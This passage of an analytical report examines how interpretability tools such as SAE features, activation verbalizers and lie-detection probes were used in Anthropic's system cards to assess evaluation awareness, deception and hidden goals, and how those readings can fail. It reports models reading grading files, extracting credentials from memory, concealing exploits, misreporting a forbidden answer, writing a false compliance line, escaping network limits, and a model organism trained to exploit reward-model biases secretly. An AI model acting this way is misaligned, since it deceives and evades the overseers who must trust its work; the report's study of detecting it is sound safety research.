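which is about 40% when p is only 1%. Errors within one transcript probably cluster, which would bring the figure down. Anthropic had also picked the blackmail test partly because it is so contrived, so a high rate is no surprise. But if the oracle was broadly right, the model still suspected a test in many of the runs that were supposed to show how it behaves without that suspicion. The good results under suppression are then less reassuring, for Sonnet 4.5 as well as Opus 4.6.

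Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic gave the British institute an early version of Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two predecessors. But when the testers asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also tested an early version of the model. It saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to count its work as evidence either way. Anthropic was more confident. It wrote that evaluation awareness was not preventing it from learning about important problems, citing its improved tests, its interpretability tools and what it had seen in pilot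 use. The feature readings therefore supported behavioural tests from which Apollo thought it could learn very little, but they did not decide the release. As with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic set the model's safety level based on its dangerous skills, and it wrote that none of the misbehaviour it found was serious enough to affect deployment.

### Claude Mythos Preview: from active features to awareness

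By April 2026, readings of the model's internals were among the headline findings. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that Claude Mythos Preview "privately considers" that it may be facing a test, without saying so. Anthropic judged this rate low enough to conclude, together with other evidence, that it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

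The verbalizer in this card is the technique Anthropic called an activation oracle in February. The company warned that the technique "may confabulate". Anthropic's argument from the 29% figure depends on the other 71% of transcripts, in which the verbalizer detected no suspicion. If it missed suspicion there, good behaviour in those transcripts is weaker evidence than it appears. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, because Anthropic had not applied the method to previous models.

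*Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the card, gives examples that show how hard individual readings are to interpret. In one test, a user tried to buy uranium through an online black market. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation. The verbalizer's output described an "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". That might reflect a suspicion the model left out of its written reasoning, or it might be a fair description of the text, since few people outside safety tests ask a chatbot for uranium.

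Anthropic again suppressed directions related to testing. According to *Section 4b*, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its average misbehaviour score remained below those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with nothing suppressed. This matches the pattern from February and supports the limited conclusion that some of the model's resistance to misuse depends on these directions. There was no sign that they were masking much more deceptive behaviour.

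The company also monitored features during training on a larger scale than before. It chose features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress, recorded each one's highest value in a sample of transcripts, and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude models then sorted the results, and people read the most worrying groups. The feature labelled "strategic manipulation" led the researchers to a session in which the model searched the computer for the files that said how its work would be graded, and found them. The misconduct is plain from the transcript itself, and the feature was useful because it helped people find it. A label can be much less accurate and still serve that purpose than if it were used to support a claim about motive.

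In another flagged session, the task required deleting files, but a bug of Anthropic's left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the session would teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". The published evidence is one active feature with a striking label, but Anthropic's wording implies that the model made a moral judgement. The worry about training was easy to act on and only had to be plausible, so the over-claiming probably did little harm.

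### Claims about wrongdoing in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's most consequential claim, made in its summary, was that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". The case studies behind it vary in strength, and the researchers' conclusion about one of them was noticeably weaker than the general claim. In that session, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed this before, the model searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active. The researchers wrote that neither the features nor the verbalizer gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, although both indicated that it might have known they were unsafe or crossed a boundary.

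They also steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature in this session. Strengthening it moderately made the model stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. This was surprising because, if the feature simply drove the behaviour, strengthening it should have made the model hunt harder. Weakening the feature also ended the hunt, but in that case the model never considered looking in memory and carried on by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths.

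Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and the sense that it is bad. This is decent evidence that the model uses the feature, but it makes the feature hard to use as a warning sign. A high score could mean that the model is about to misbehave or that it is about to refuse. A developer that trained the model to suppress the feature might also remove whatever was stopping the model from misbehaving.

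In steering experiments on other sessions, researchers cut real transcripts off just before a destructive action, such as deleting files that nobody had asked the model to delete, and had the model continue. Strengthening directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, which few people would have guessed from the labels. Strengthening directions for frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism had the opposite effect. The changes were roughly 4–6% (*Section 4b*). The same emotional pattern appeared before destructive actions in transcripts without steering, which makes this one of the better-supported findings in the card. A monitor designed to detect distress would therefore have targeted the wrong emotions.

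The card reports no steering experiment for the self-deleting exploit in the opening example. The interpretation rests on which features were active and on the verbalizer's output, which described the action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". This is weak evidence that the model was aware of deceiving anybody, compared with the case of the tool that returned 492, where the researchers traced the cause before they judged the motive. It is good evidence that the model represented the clean-up as concealment. The verbalizer's agreement with the SAE features strengthens that evidence somewhat, though both tools read activations from the same model and either may respond to the surrounding text.

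The evidence is stronger in the second cover-up that Anthropic describes, mainly because the model wrote down its motive. The model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search returned the answer anyway. The model submitted it without saying so and widened its stated margin of error, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, but they add little to what the model wrote. The researchers also used the features to assess whether the model had meant to find the answer, which the text could not settle. None of the worrying features had been active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the access was "genuinely accidental". Because this inference relies on inactive features, it is only as reliable as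 the SAE's coverage of intentions to cheat. An innocent bug in the search query is also the more ordinary explanation.

### Whether Mythos Preview had a hidden goal

After investigating these incidents, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying, at least loosely, to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means, and that it was not pursuing a hidden goal of its own. This is the card's most important conclusion for judging whether the model is safe. A model that breaks rules to finish a task may do serious damage, but it has no reason to behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity.

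The features gave this some support. As the model searched for credentials, one feature was active after each failed attempt, others related to switching to a fallback method, and another, which responds to words like "jackpot", grew stronger as the model got closer. Anthropic speculated that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. Most of the evidence is behavioural, however. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and reached the internet. In every case the researchers saw, it used the access only for the task. Automated monitoring of internal use found no long-running deception.

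This inference is reasonable, and "fairly confident" is about the right strength for it. The researchers checked only features for concepts they had listed in advance or come across in suspicious transcripts, so they would have missed a hidden goal that fit none of those concepts or that the SAE had not learned. They also had trouble explaining how training had changed the model's behavior, because a single feature's effect often changed during training. Searching the training data for a telling phrase or command sometimes revealed a cause that the features had not.

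Interpretability played a part in one decision about Mythos Preview. The 24-hour check before internal use included an audit with evaluation awareness suppressed, and research leadership reviewed the combined findings before lifting the block. Anthropic called the check a "coarse go/no-go" test, and it produced no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most worrying behaviour was seen only later, in monitored use, mainly because the check had included too few long working sessions. Suppressing evaluation awareness does little to make up for leaving out the situations in which the model misbehaves.

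### What later Claude cards kept

Anthropic ran the suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and then on Claude Opus 4.7, which it also released in April 2026. It used other methods less consistently. Attribution graphs had been the most useful for explaining the behaviour of Opus 4.6, but the Mythos Preview card omits them from its list of recurring methods and adds directions for emotions and personality traits.

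Opus 4.7 produced the most concerning result of the series. According to the technology site allthings.how, fewer than 1% of transcripts in the basic audit mentioned evaluation, but suppressing evaluation awareness raised deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. In Mythos Preview, the same suppression had barely changed deception. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released Opus 4.7 before fully resolving it. Anthropic had also asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of the alignment chapter, and the review mentioned open questions about these results and the time pressure behind the assessment.

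It is hard to know how bad this finding was, because suppression could have revealed a model that deceives people when it thinks nobody is testing it, or it could have disturbed whatever keeps the model honest. Anthropic's release of the model shows that it did not require good behaviour under suppression, which reduces the damage a false alarm can do. Readers should also be careful about reassuring results from other models, because a good result should not count strongly in favour of release if a bad one does not count strongly against it.

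Claims about awareness have become shorter and firmer. Anthropic's detailed analysis of Mythos Preview described "some degree of awareness that the action is unsafe, or violates rules". In the executive summary of the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Knowing that an action is risky is different from knowing that it breaks a rule or that it is transgressive, and someone who reads only the newer card's summary sees the strongest of these claims.

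*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of the May 2026 card, praises Anthropic for being thorough and honest about limits but argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. It argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness, and that many of the evaluators are models from the same family as the one under test, so their agreement may come from shared assumptions. The concern about shared assumptions also applies to feature readings. Claude models wrote most of the feature labels for Sonnet 4.5, sorted the flagged transcripts for Mythos Preview, and graded the oracle's descriptions for Opus 4.6. If they tend to read suspicion or guilt into ambiguous phrases, several stages of the analysis may repeat the same mistake.

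In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic referred to its "increased uncertainty" after the cybersecurity incidents that had led it to raise its risk rating in August.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

All of these findings come from one company, Anthropic, which publishes unusually long system cards. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the major developers' cards in his newsletter. His *GPT 5.5* calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. His *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts a 150-page card from Anthropic with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which mentions some tests without giving their results. He adds that Anthropic's card also omits test results in several places.

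These comparisons show how much the companies disclose, not how closely they examine their models' activations. A developer that publishes a short card may have looked inside its model and found nothing, found something and not disclosed it, or not looked. Disclosure also affects who gets criticised. Outsiders can check Anthropic's summary claims against the transcripts and steering results behind them, and object where the summary goes too far. If another company relied on an unpublished feature reading when it decided to release a model, outsiders could not check that reading for mistakes.

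## How a feature reading can be wrong

When a developer publishes a reading, outsiders can ask how often the same tools give wrong answers when the right answer is known. Researchers have tested this many times since 2025, mostly on small open models. They found errors at every stage, from the feature itself to the steering experiment that is meant to confirm its label. Some errors would make a harmless model look harmful, and others would hide a fault.

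### Features in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the analysis tested a very large number of spots and didn't correct for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar mistake with BERT, an older language model. Researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe on the activations could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance. Even a random network's activations carry some information about the input words, which was probably enough for the probe.

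The paper's basic remedy, which takes little extra work, is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and count only the difference between the two results. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

SAEs have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on both the randomized and the original models, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to predict which words the feature was active on. In the larger models, labels for the randomized versions did about as well as labels for the trained ones.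 A control that gave every word fresh random numbers each time it appeared scored near chance, so the test does not give high scores to every set of features.

However, features in the scrambled networks mostly responded to one word or a handful of words at every layer, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. A feature that is active on many differently worded acts of concealment is therefore unlikely to come only from structure that scrambled networks also have. A feature that is active only on "hide" and "secret" might, and the standard score would not distinguish the two.

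*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction started at random, and its cosine similarity to that starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or above during training. Labels for these features scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The single best feature for detecting a concept, such as the language of a text, scored 0.69 in this version and 0.72 in a normal SAE.

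These directions were only partly random. A direction of length one can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a component of 0.6 along any direction at right angles to that starting point. In the model tested, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows a lot of learning. With completely fixed random directions, one type of SAE explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after normal training. The experiment is good evidence that the usual scores hardly distinguish a well-trained SAE from a deliberately constrained one. It doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

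The other experiment is more worrying for safety work. It used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features to test how well four types of SAE could recover those features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. They almost always missed the rare ones.

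Examples of a model concealing its own actions are presumably rare in an SAE's training text, so the SAE may have no feature for that concept. This weakens Anthropic's inference from inactive features that Mythos Preview had come across a forbidden answer by accident. The artificial setup is simpler than a real model because its features occur independently of each other, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But a high reconstruction score still gives little assurance that the dictionary contains a particular rare concept.

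### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

An SAE may learn a real feature but with odd boundaries. One cause is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature scores. Suppose a model represents deception and phishing emails by orthogonal unit vectors d and p, and its activation on a phishing email is d + p. An SAE with a separate feature for each would give both a score of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single feature along (d + p)/√2 could reconstruct the same activation with a score of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4λ.

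Training favours a single feature that represents both phishing and deception. Every phishing email is deceptive, so the sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses no accuracy when its general deception feature stays inactive on phishing emails. Researchers call this feature absorption. Someone who checked the passages that activate the general feature most strongly would find deception in all of them and see no sign that it misses phishing emails.

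The size of the dictionary can also make a reading wrong. A larger SAE may split one concept into several features, so a team that monitors only one of them sees only part of the concept. An SAE with too few features may blend concepts that often occur together, which is called hedging. A feature for deception could then activate on text about secrecy or money.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a reader's notes on a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists absorption among the problems the team encountered. It also says that features which look interpretable often stay inactive on passages that fit their label, and that weak activations don't seem to be interpretable at all. A developer could therefore be misled by treating an inactive feature as evidence of innocence or by reading meaning into a weakly active one.

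The usual test of a label misses these errors because it is too easy. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a language model wrote a label from up to 15 passages on which the feature was most active. A second copy then used the label to sort 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature and half of which were random text that did not. A feature that responds to scripts for deleting files could pass under the label "deleting files", "concealment" or "computer crime", because any of the three distinguishes such scripts from random web text. A useful test needs near misses, such as the innocent scripts in the earlier deletion example.

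An absurd feature label does little damage because people notice that it is wrong. The feature that rose most on Anthropic's financial crime tests for Sonnet 4.5 was labelled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", and nobody concluded that the model was thinking about sex. If the same procedure had given the label "covering up fraud" to a feature that tracked document layout, the label would have been just as wrong but plausible enough to be mistaken for a finding.

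### Descriptions that repeat the text

Tools that describe activations in sentences are prone to text inversion, so a description can be accurate and still add nothing to the transcript. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two predecessors of the NLA, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT trains a language model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does. Patchscopes feeds an activation into a model that has had no special training. Earlier researchers had tested both tools by having them answer questions, such as which currency a country uses, from the activations of a model that had just read the country's name.

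Li and colleagues compared LIT and Patchscopes, two tools that read a model's activations, with a model given the same questions and only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT answered 64% correctly on average, Patchscopes 38%, and the text-only model 64%. With Ministral, another small model, LIT answered 61% correctly, Patchscopes 27%, and the text-only model 68%. On average, neither tool did better than the text-only model, so success on these tests could not show that the tools' answers reflected the model's internals.

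They then invented people and trained a model on their biographies, which were not in the verbalizer's training data. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and when they made up both the names and the facts, it was never right. In a final test, they trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. A verbalizer that reported only what was in the activations would have scored zero. LIT got between 12% and 45% right, depending on the question, because its answers came from its own training.

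All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two contain roughly the same knowledge. That should make the verbalizer's descriptions more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell which of the two models the information in them came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all their main tests of NLA quality, so they use those tests only to compare NLAs with each other. They also saw NLAs copy whole sentences from the text. The limit of about 500 tokens keeps a description from reproducing a long text completely, but a safety team is usually interested in only one or two facts, which would fit.

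The obvious control for a reading such as "the model suspects a test" is to give another model only the transcript and ask what is going on. If this text-only reader gives the same answer as the verbalizer, as it probably would about the user shopping for uranium, the verbalizer may still be right about the model, but its answer adds little evidence beyond the transcript.

Some readings did contain information that was not in the text. In the experiment with three versions of a model that each had a different secret word, the descriptions differed even though the text was identical. The study of early Opus 4.6 versions that replied in the wrong language is a more useful guide to real audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used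 it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the user's drink from vodka to champagne, so the vodka was not the cause.

The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the user's supposed native language. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A tool that only summarised the English messages would have been unlikely to lead them to these examples.

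### Invented descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false statements. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and check them against the text. A follow-up from the MATS research training programme, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports that the text supported 64% of claims about its general theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or other entity, and 24% of claims about specific details. False claims did not become noticeably rarer as training went on.

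These figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter most in a system card are about the model's reasoning, and those normally can't be checked against a known answer unless someone planted it in advance, as in a blind audit. In one session, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and put the line No_macro_used=True at the top of its script. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the work. The false line in the script supports the theme of deception independently of the NLA. The grader appears only in the NLA's description, so a reader has to decide whether to treat it as a theme or as one of the details that are usually wrong.

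The MATS follow-up shows that the training objective does little to stop an NLA from making things up. It trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied the Claude-written summaries that the verbalizer first learns from. One experiment added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer stopped producing it within the first 12% of the main training stage, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation. Another experiment used summaries in which Claude had been asked to make every statement false. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible.

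The normal NLA also made few plausible claims, and their share fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training stage. Much of the reconstruction seems to depend on the last part of each description, which quotes the word where the text breaks off. An NLA whose starting summaries consisted only of that part still explained 67% of the variance. The Opus 4.6 NLA explained less of the variance (61%) but made far more plausible claims. Larger models therefore probably do better.

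*fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, an informal report on a single open model, suggests that false details may even help the reconstruction. About 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in its NLA's descriptions had no support in the text, yet swapping them for others of the same kind damaged the reconstruction three times as much as rewriting the general themes. This is in some tension with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting true claims does more damage than deleting false ones, though the two experiments altered the descriptions differently.

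In the informal report, adding a reward for naming things that appear in the text raised the share of supported details from about 12% to 42%, with no loss of reconstruction. This helps people who read the descriptions, but it rewards the verbalizer for repeating the text. A description could get every name right and still be just as wrong about what the model was going to do with them.

Anthropic's defence of NLAs relies more on themes and comparisons than on individual sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between the descriptions and SAE features, although they found the agreement hard to measure because the descriptions are more specific than the features. An SAE cannot invent details such as a royal chronicle, so its agreement is useful evidence that the verbalizer did not invent a theme. It is much weaker evidence about whether the theme comes from the text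 or from the model's own plans.

The procedure for counting unstated suspicion samples 50 of the verbalizer's descriptions from each transcript and flags the transcript if even one mentions a test. As a control, the researchers ran it on 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside Anthropic. It flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. Even if both flags had been false, a rate of 4% would mean that the verbalizer wrongly mentions a test at only about one token in 1,200, assuming independent errors. The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Pure invention therefore explains these results poorly, but ordinary programming work is an easy control, and the error rate may be higher on text that looks like a test.

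The same measurement missed suspicion that the model had put in writing. In the blackmail scenario, the verbalizer flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the model's own words did. This was partly because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage in which the model mentioned a test. But even the tokens right next to such a passage had descriptions with no sign of suspicion, so the absence of suspicion in the tool's descriptions should not reassure anybody very much.

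### Detectors that learned the format

A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training examples instead of the concept it is meant to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could reduce this problem. They expected that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to learn such patterns than an ordinary probe, which uses the whole activation. They trained both kinds to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals) that they had kept out of training. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE-based probes did worse. Because of this and similar work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

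Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and bad data, until the researchers achieved much the same with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results". They don't rule out other uses for SAEs. Both results remove a reason to prefer an SAE reading to a simple probe, though neither shows that an SAE reading is false.

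Ordinary probes have since proved unreliable too, at least as lie detectors. Researchers usually report their performance as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a detector on a 70-billion-weight version of Llama. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in the test were spontaneous, and the model wrote the rest under instructions to deceive. The detector was almost perfect on the instructed lies but barely better than guessing on the spontaneous ones.

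The overall AUC could hardly have revealed poor performance on uninstructed lies, because 96% of the lies were instructed. A detector with an AUC of 1 on instructed lies and 0.5 on uninstructed ones would still score 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.98. The uninstructed lies are the ones that matter to a developer that wants to know whether its model lies to users.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested what lie-detection probes respond to. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them honest and half written in the role of somebody with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes failed to flag the false answers, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues count the role-played answers as lies because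 the user gets the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role, though one could object that an actor isn't lying.

Their other tests avoid that objection by separating truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe has to compare "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience instead of truth will score the false answer higher. The other two tests separate truth from how likely the model was to write the answer, and from the beliefs of a character it was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a test can miss such a failure. Two probes scored perfectly on fresh examples in which the model had complied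 with its instructions. On another set of trials, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080, far worse than guessing.

Some of these mistakes are easy to see in a study's design. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about one subject that then detected lies about others. Every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the difference between the two kinds of prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found that the choice of instructions used to build a deception probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in its performance.

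Probes for evaluation awareness are prone to this problem because tests tend to share a format, with numbered options and tidy instructions. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested the effects of prompt layout and purpose separately in one small Llama model. It suggests that the probes may respond to the layout, and warns that developers who rely on them could overestimate how much a model knows about its situation. According to *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), even the ranking of models by awareness depends on how the experimenter worded the prompts that define the probe's direction. Averaging over many wordings helps with this, but testing each model on more questions doesn't.

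*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to write a marker when it represents that it is being evaluated but does not say so. The marker provides something closer to ground truth for checking a reading. The best of ten probes predicted the marker with a median AUC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. Four directions built by subtracting contrasting prompts, including one that the paper labels "Anthropic", had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, which is close to chance. Anthropic built some of its steering directions by the same general method. The result is a good reason to ask for a check on the model in question, but it does not show that Anthropic's directions failed in Claude, because a model trained to have this trait may represent it differently from a model that picked it up naturally.

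Many of these criticisms can be answered, mostly by using better examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the failures of one set of probes to narrow training data. When trained on lies in varied styles, the probes had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe from simple facts, including cases where the true answer broke an instruction, and it passed all three of their tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or ordinary use. Such a probe can't be detecting layout, though it might still respond to words about testing.

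Natarajan and colleagues doubt that any one probe will detect every kind of deception. Matching the probe to the kind of deception raised the AUC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best all-purpose probe. They recommend that developers decide which kind they fear and build a detector for it. That is sensible, provided a developer who finds nothing reports finding no deception of that kind, rather than no deception at all. A detector may also stop working if the developer trains the model against its signal, because the model can learn to avoid the signal while keeping the behaviour.

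### Steering that works for another reason

Steering should expose many of these errors, since a feature that only reflects the topic or layout of a text should not control what the model does next. A change in behaviour under steering is better evidence for a feature's label than the feature being active, but the change may still have little to do with what the label describes.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a test of this kind, in which they replaced some of the feature scores in the activation for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An edit is clean if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The SAE whose directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.73, and the normal one scored 0.72. Even an SAE with completely random directions scored around 0.6.

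In this test, a training procedure chooses which of about 74,000 features to replace. With so many to choose from, it can produce the required change by combining directions that mean nothing individually. A researcher who picks one feature by its label and amplifies it has much less freedom, so the result does not directly challenge most of Anthropic's experiments. It is more relevant when researchers try many features at several strengths and report the combination that worked.

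*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often have several routes to the same behaviour. If researchers block one, another may take over, and they may wrongly conclude that the model was not using the first. They can also activate a route that the model does not normally use, in which case the experiment itself causes the effect they think they have found. When Anthropic suppressed the testing directions in Mythos Preview, deception barely changed, possibly because the model could still recognise the test by another route.

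The strength of the steering also matters. In the rhyming couplet experiment, strong enough steering eliminated "rabbit", but some of the new lines stopped making sense, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a more exact intervention, replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, at its normal size. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in an older model, Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The steering result for Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that the direction can influence the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the description captured the plan the model was following.

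Researchers can also use steering to test a reading tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from the idea that it was being tested, on six evaluations. The NLA detected more suspicion when they steered towards the idea and less when they steered away from it, including on knowledge tests where the model never mentioned its suspicion. They also wrote more realistic prompts for eleven evaluations. The NLA detected less suspicion or the same amount with these prompts every time, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

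The result of either test alone could have another explanation. A tool that only describes the text would also report less suspicion when the text looks less like a test. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but the researchers made their direction from a statement that the model was being tested, so the verbalizer may have repeated what they had put in. Neither explanation fits both sets of results equally well, so together the experiments are fairly good evidence that the NLA detects a representation of being tested in the activations. They don't show whether that representation functions as a belief about the model's own situation or as a description of the kind of text it is reading.

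## Tests on models with a planted flaw

Counting a tool's errors requires cases with known answers, and there is no confirmed list of what a real model represents internally. Researchers therefore train a model organism, which is a model with a flaw they chose, and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. These exercises, called auditing games, produce a detection rate, which is the share of flawed models, or of attempts, in which the auditors find the flaw. If the organisers include some models without a planted flaw, they also get a false positive rate, which is the share of those models that the auditors wrongly report as flawed. A safety case that cites feature readings needs both rates, along with a measure of how much better auditors do with the activations than by talking to the model and reading its answers.

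### A model that pandered to its graders

Much of a chatbot's training consists of writing answers for a second model, the reward model, to score. For an auditing game in 2025, Anthropic made a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The company first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the motive.

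That is a good result, because Anthropic had worked hard to make this flaw difficult to find. But the game had only one model, which was flawed, so it can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

Later experiments cast doubt on how much SAEs contribute to this audit. Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE was mostly a complicated way of searching for incriminating training data.

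Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the audit with an NLA and an SAE trained only on generic text. It reports that the agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% without it, even when the agent had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

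The NLA therefore added at least nine percentage points, although the agent still failed more than four times in five. Two choices probably helped the NLA. The researchers knew which layer to read from earlier research, which auditors of a new model would not have. An NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, though it often mentioned particular biases. The researchers also changed the grading rules, which they thought gave too little credit for evidence from the activations. The change may well have been fair, but they were grading their own tool. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, a plain search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

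### Innocent models under suspicion

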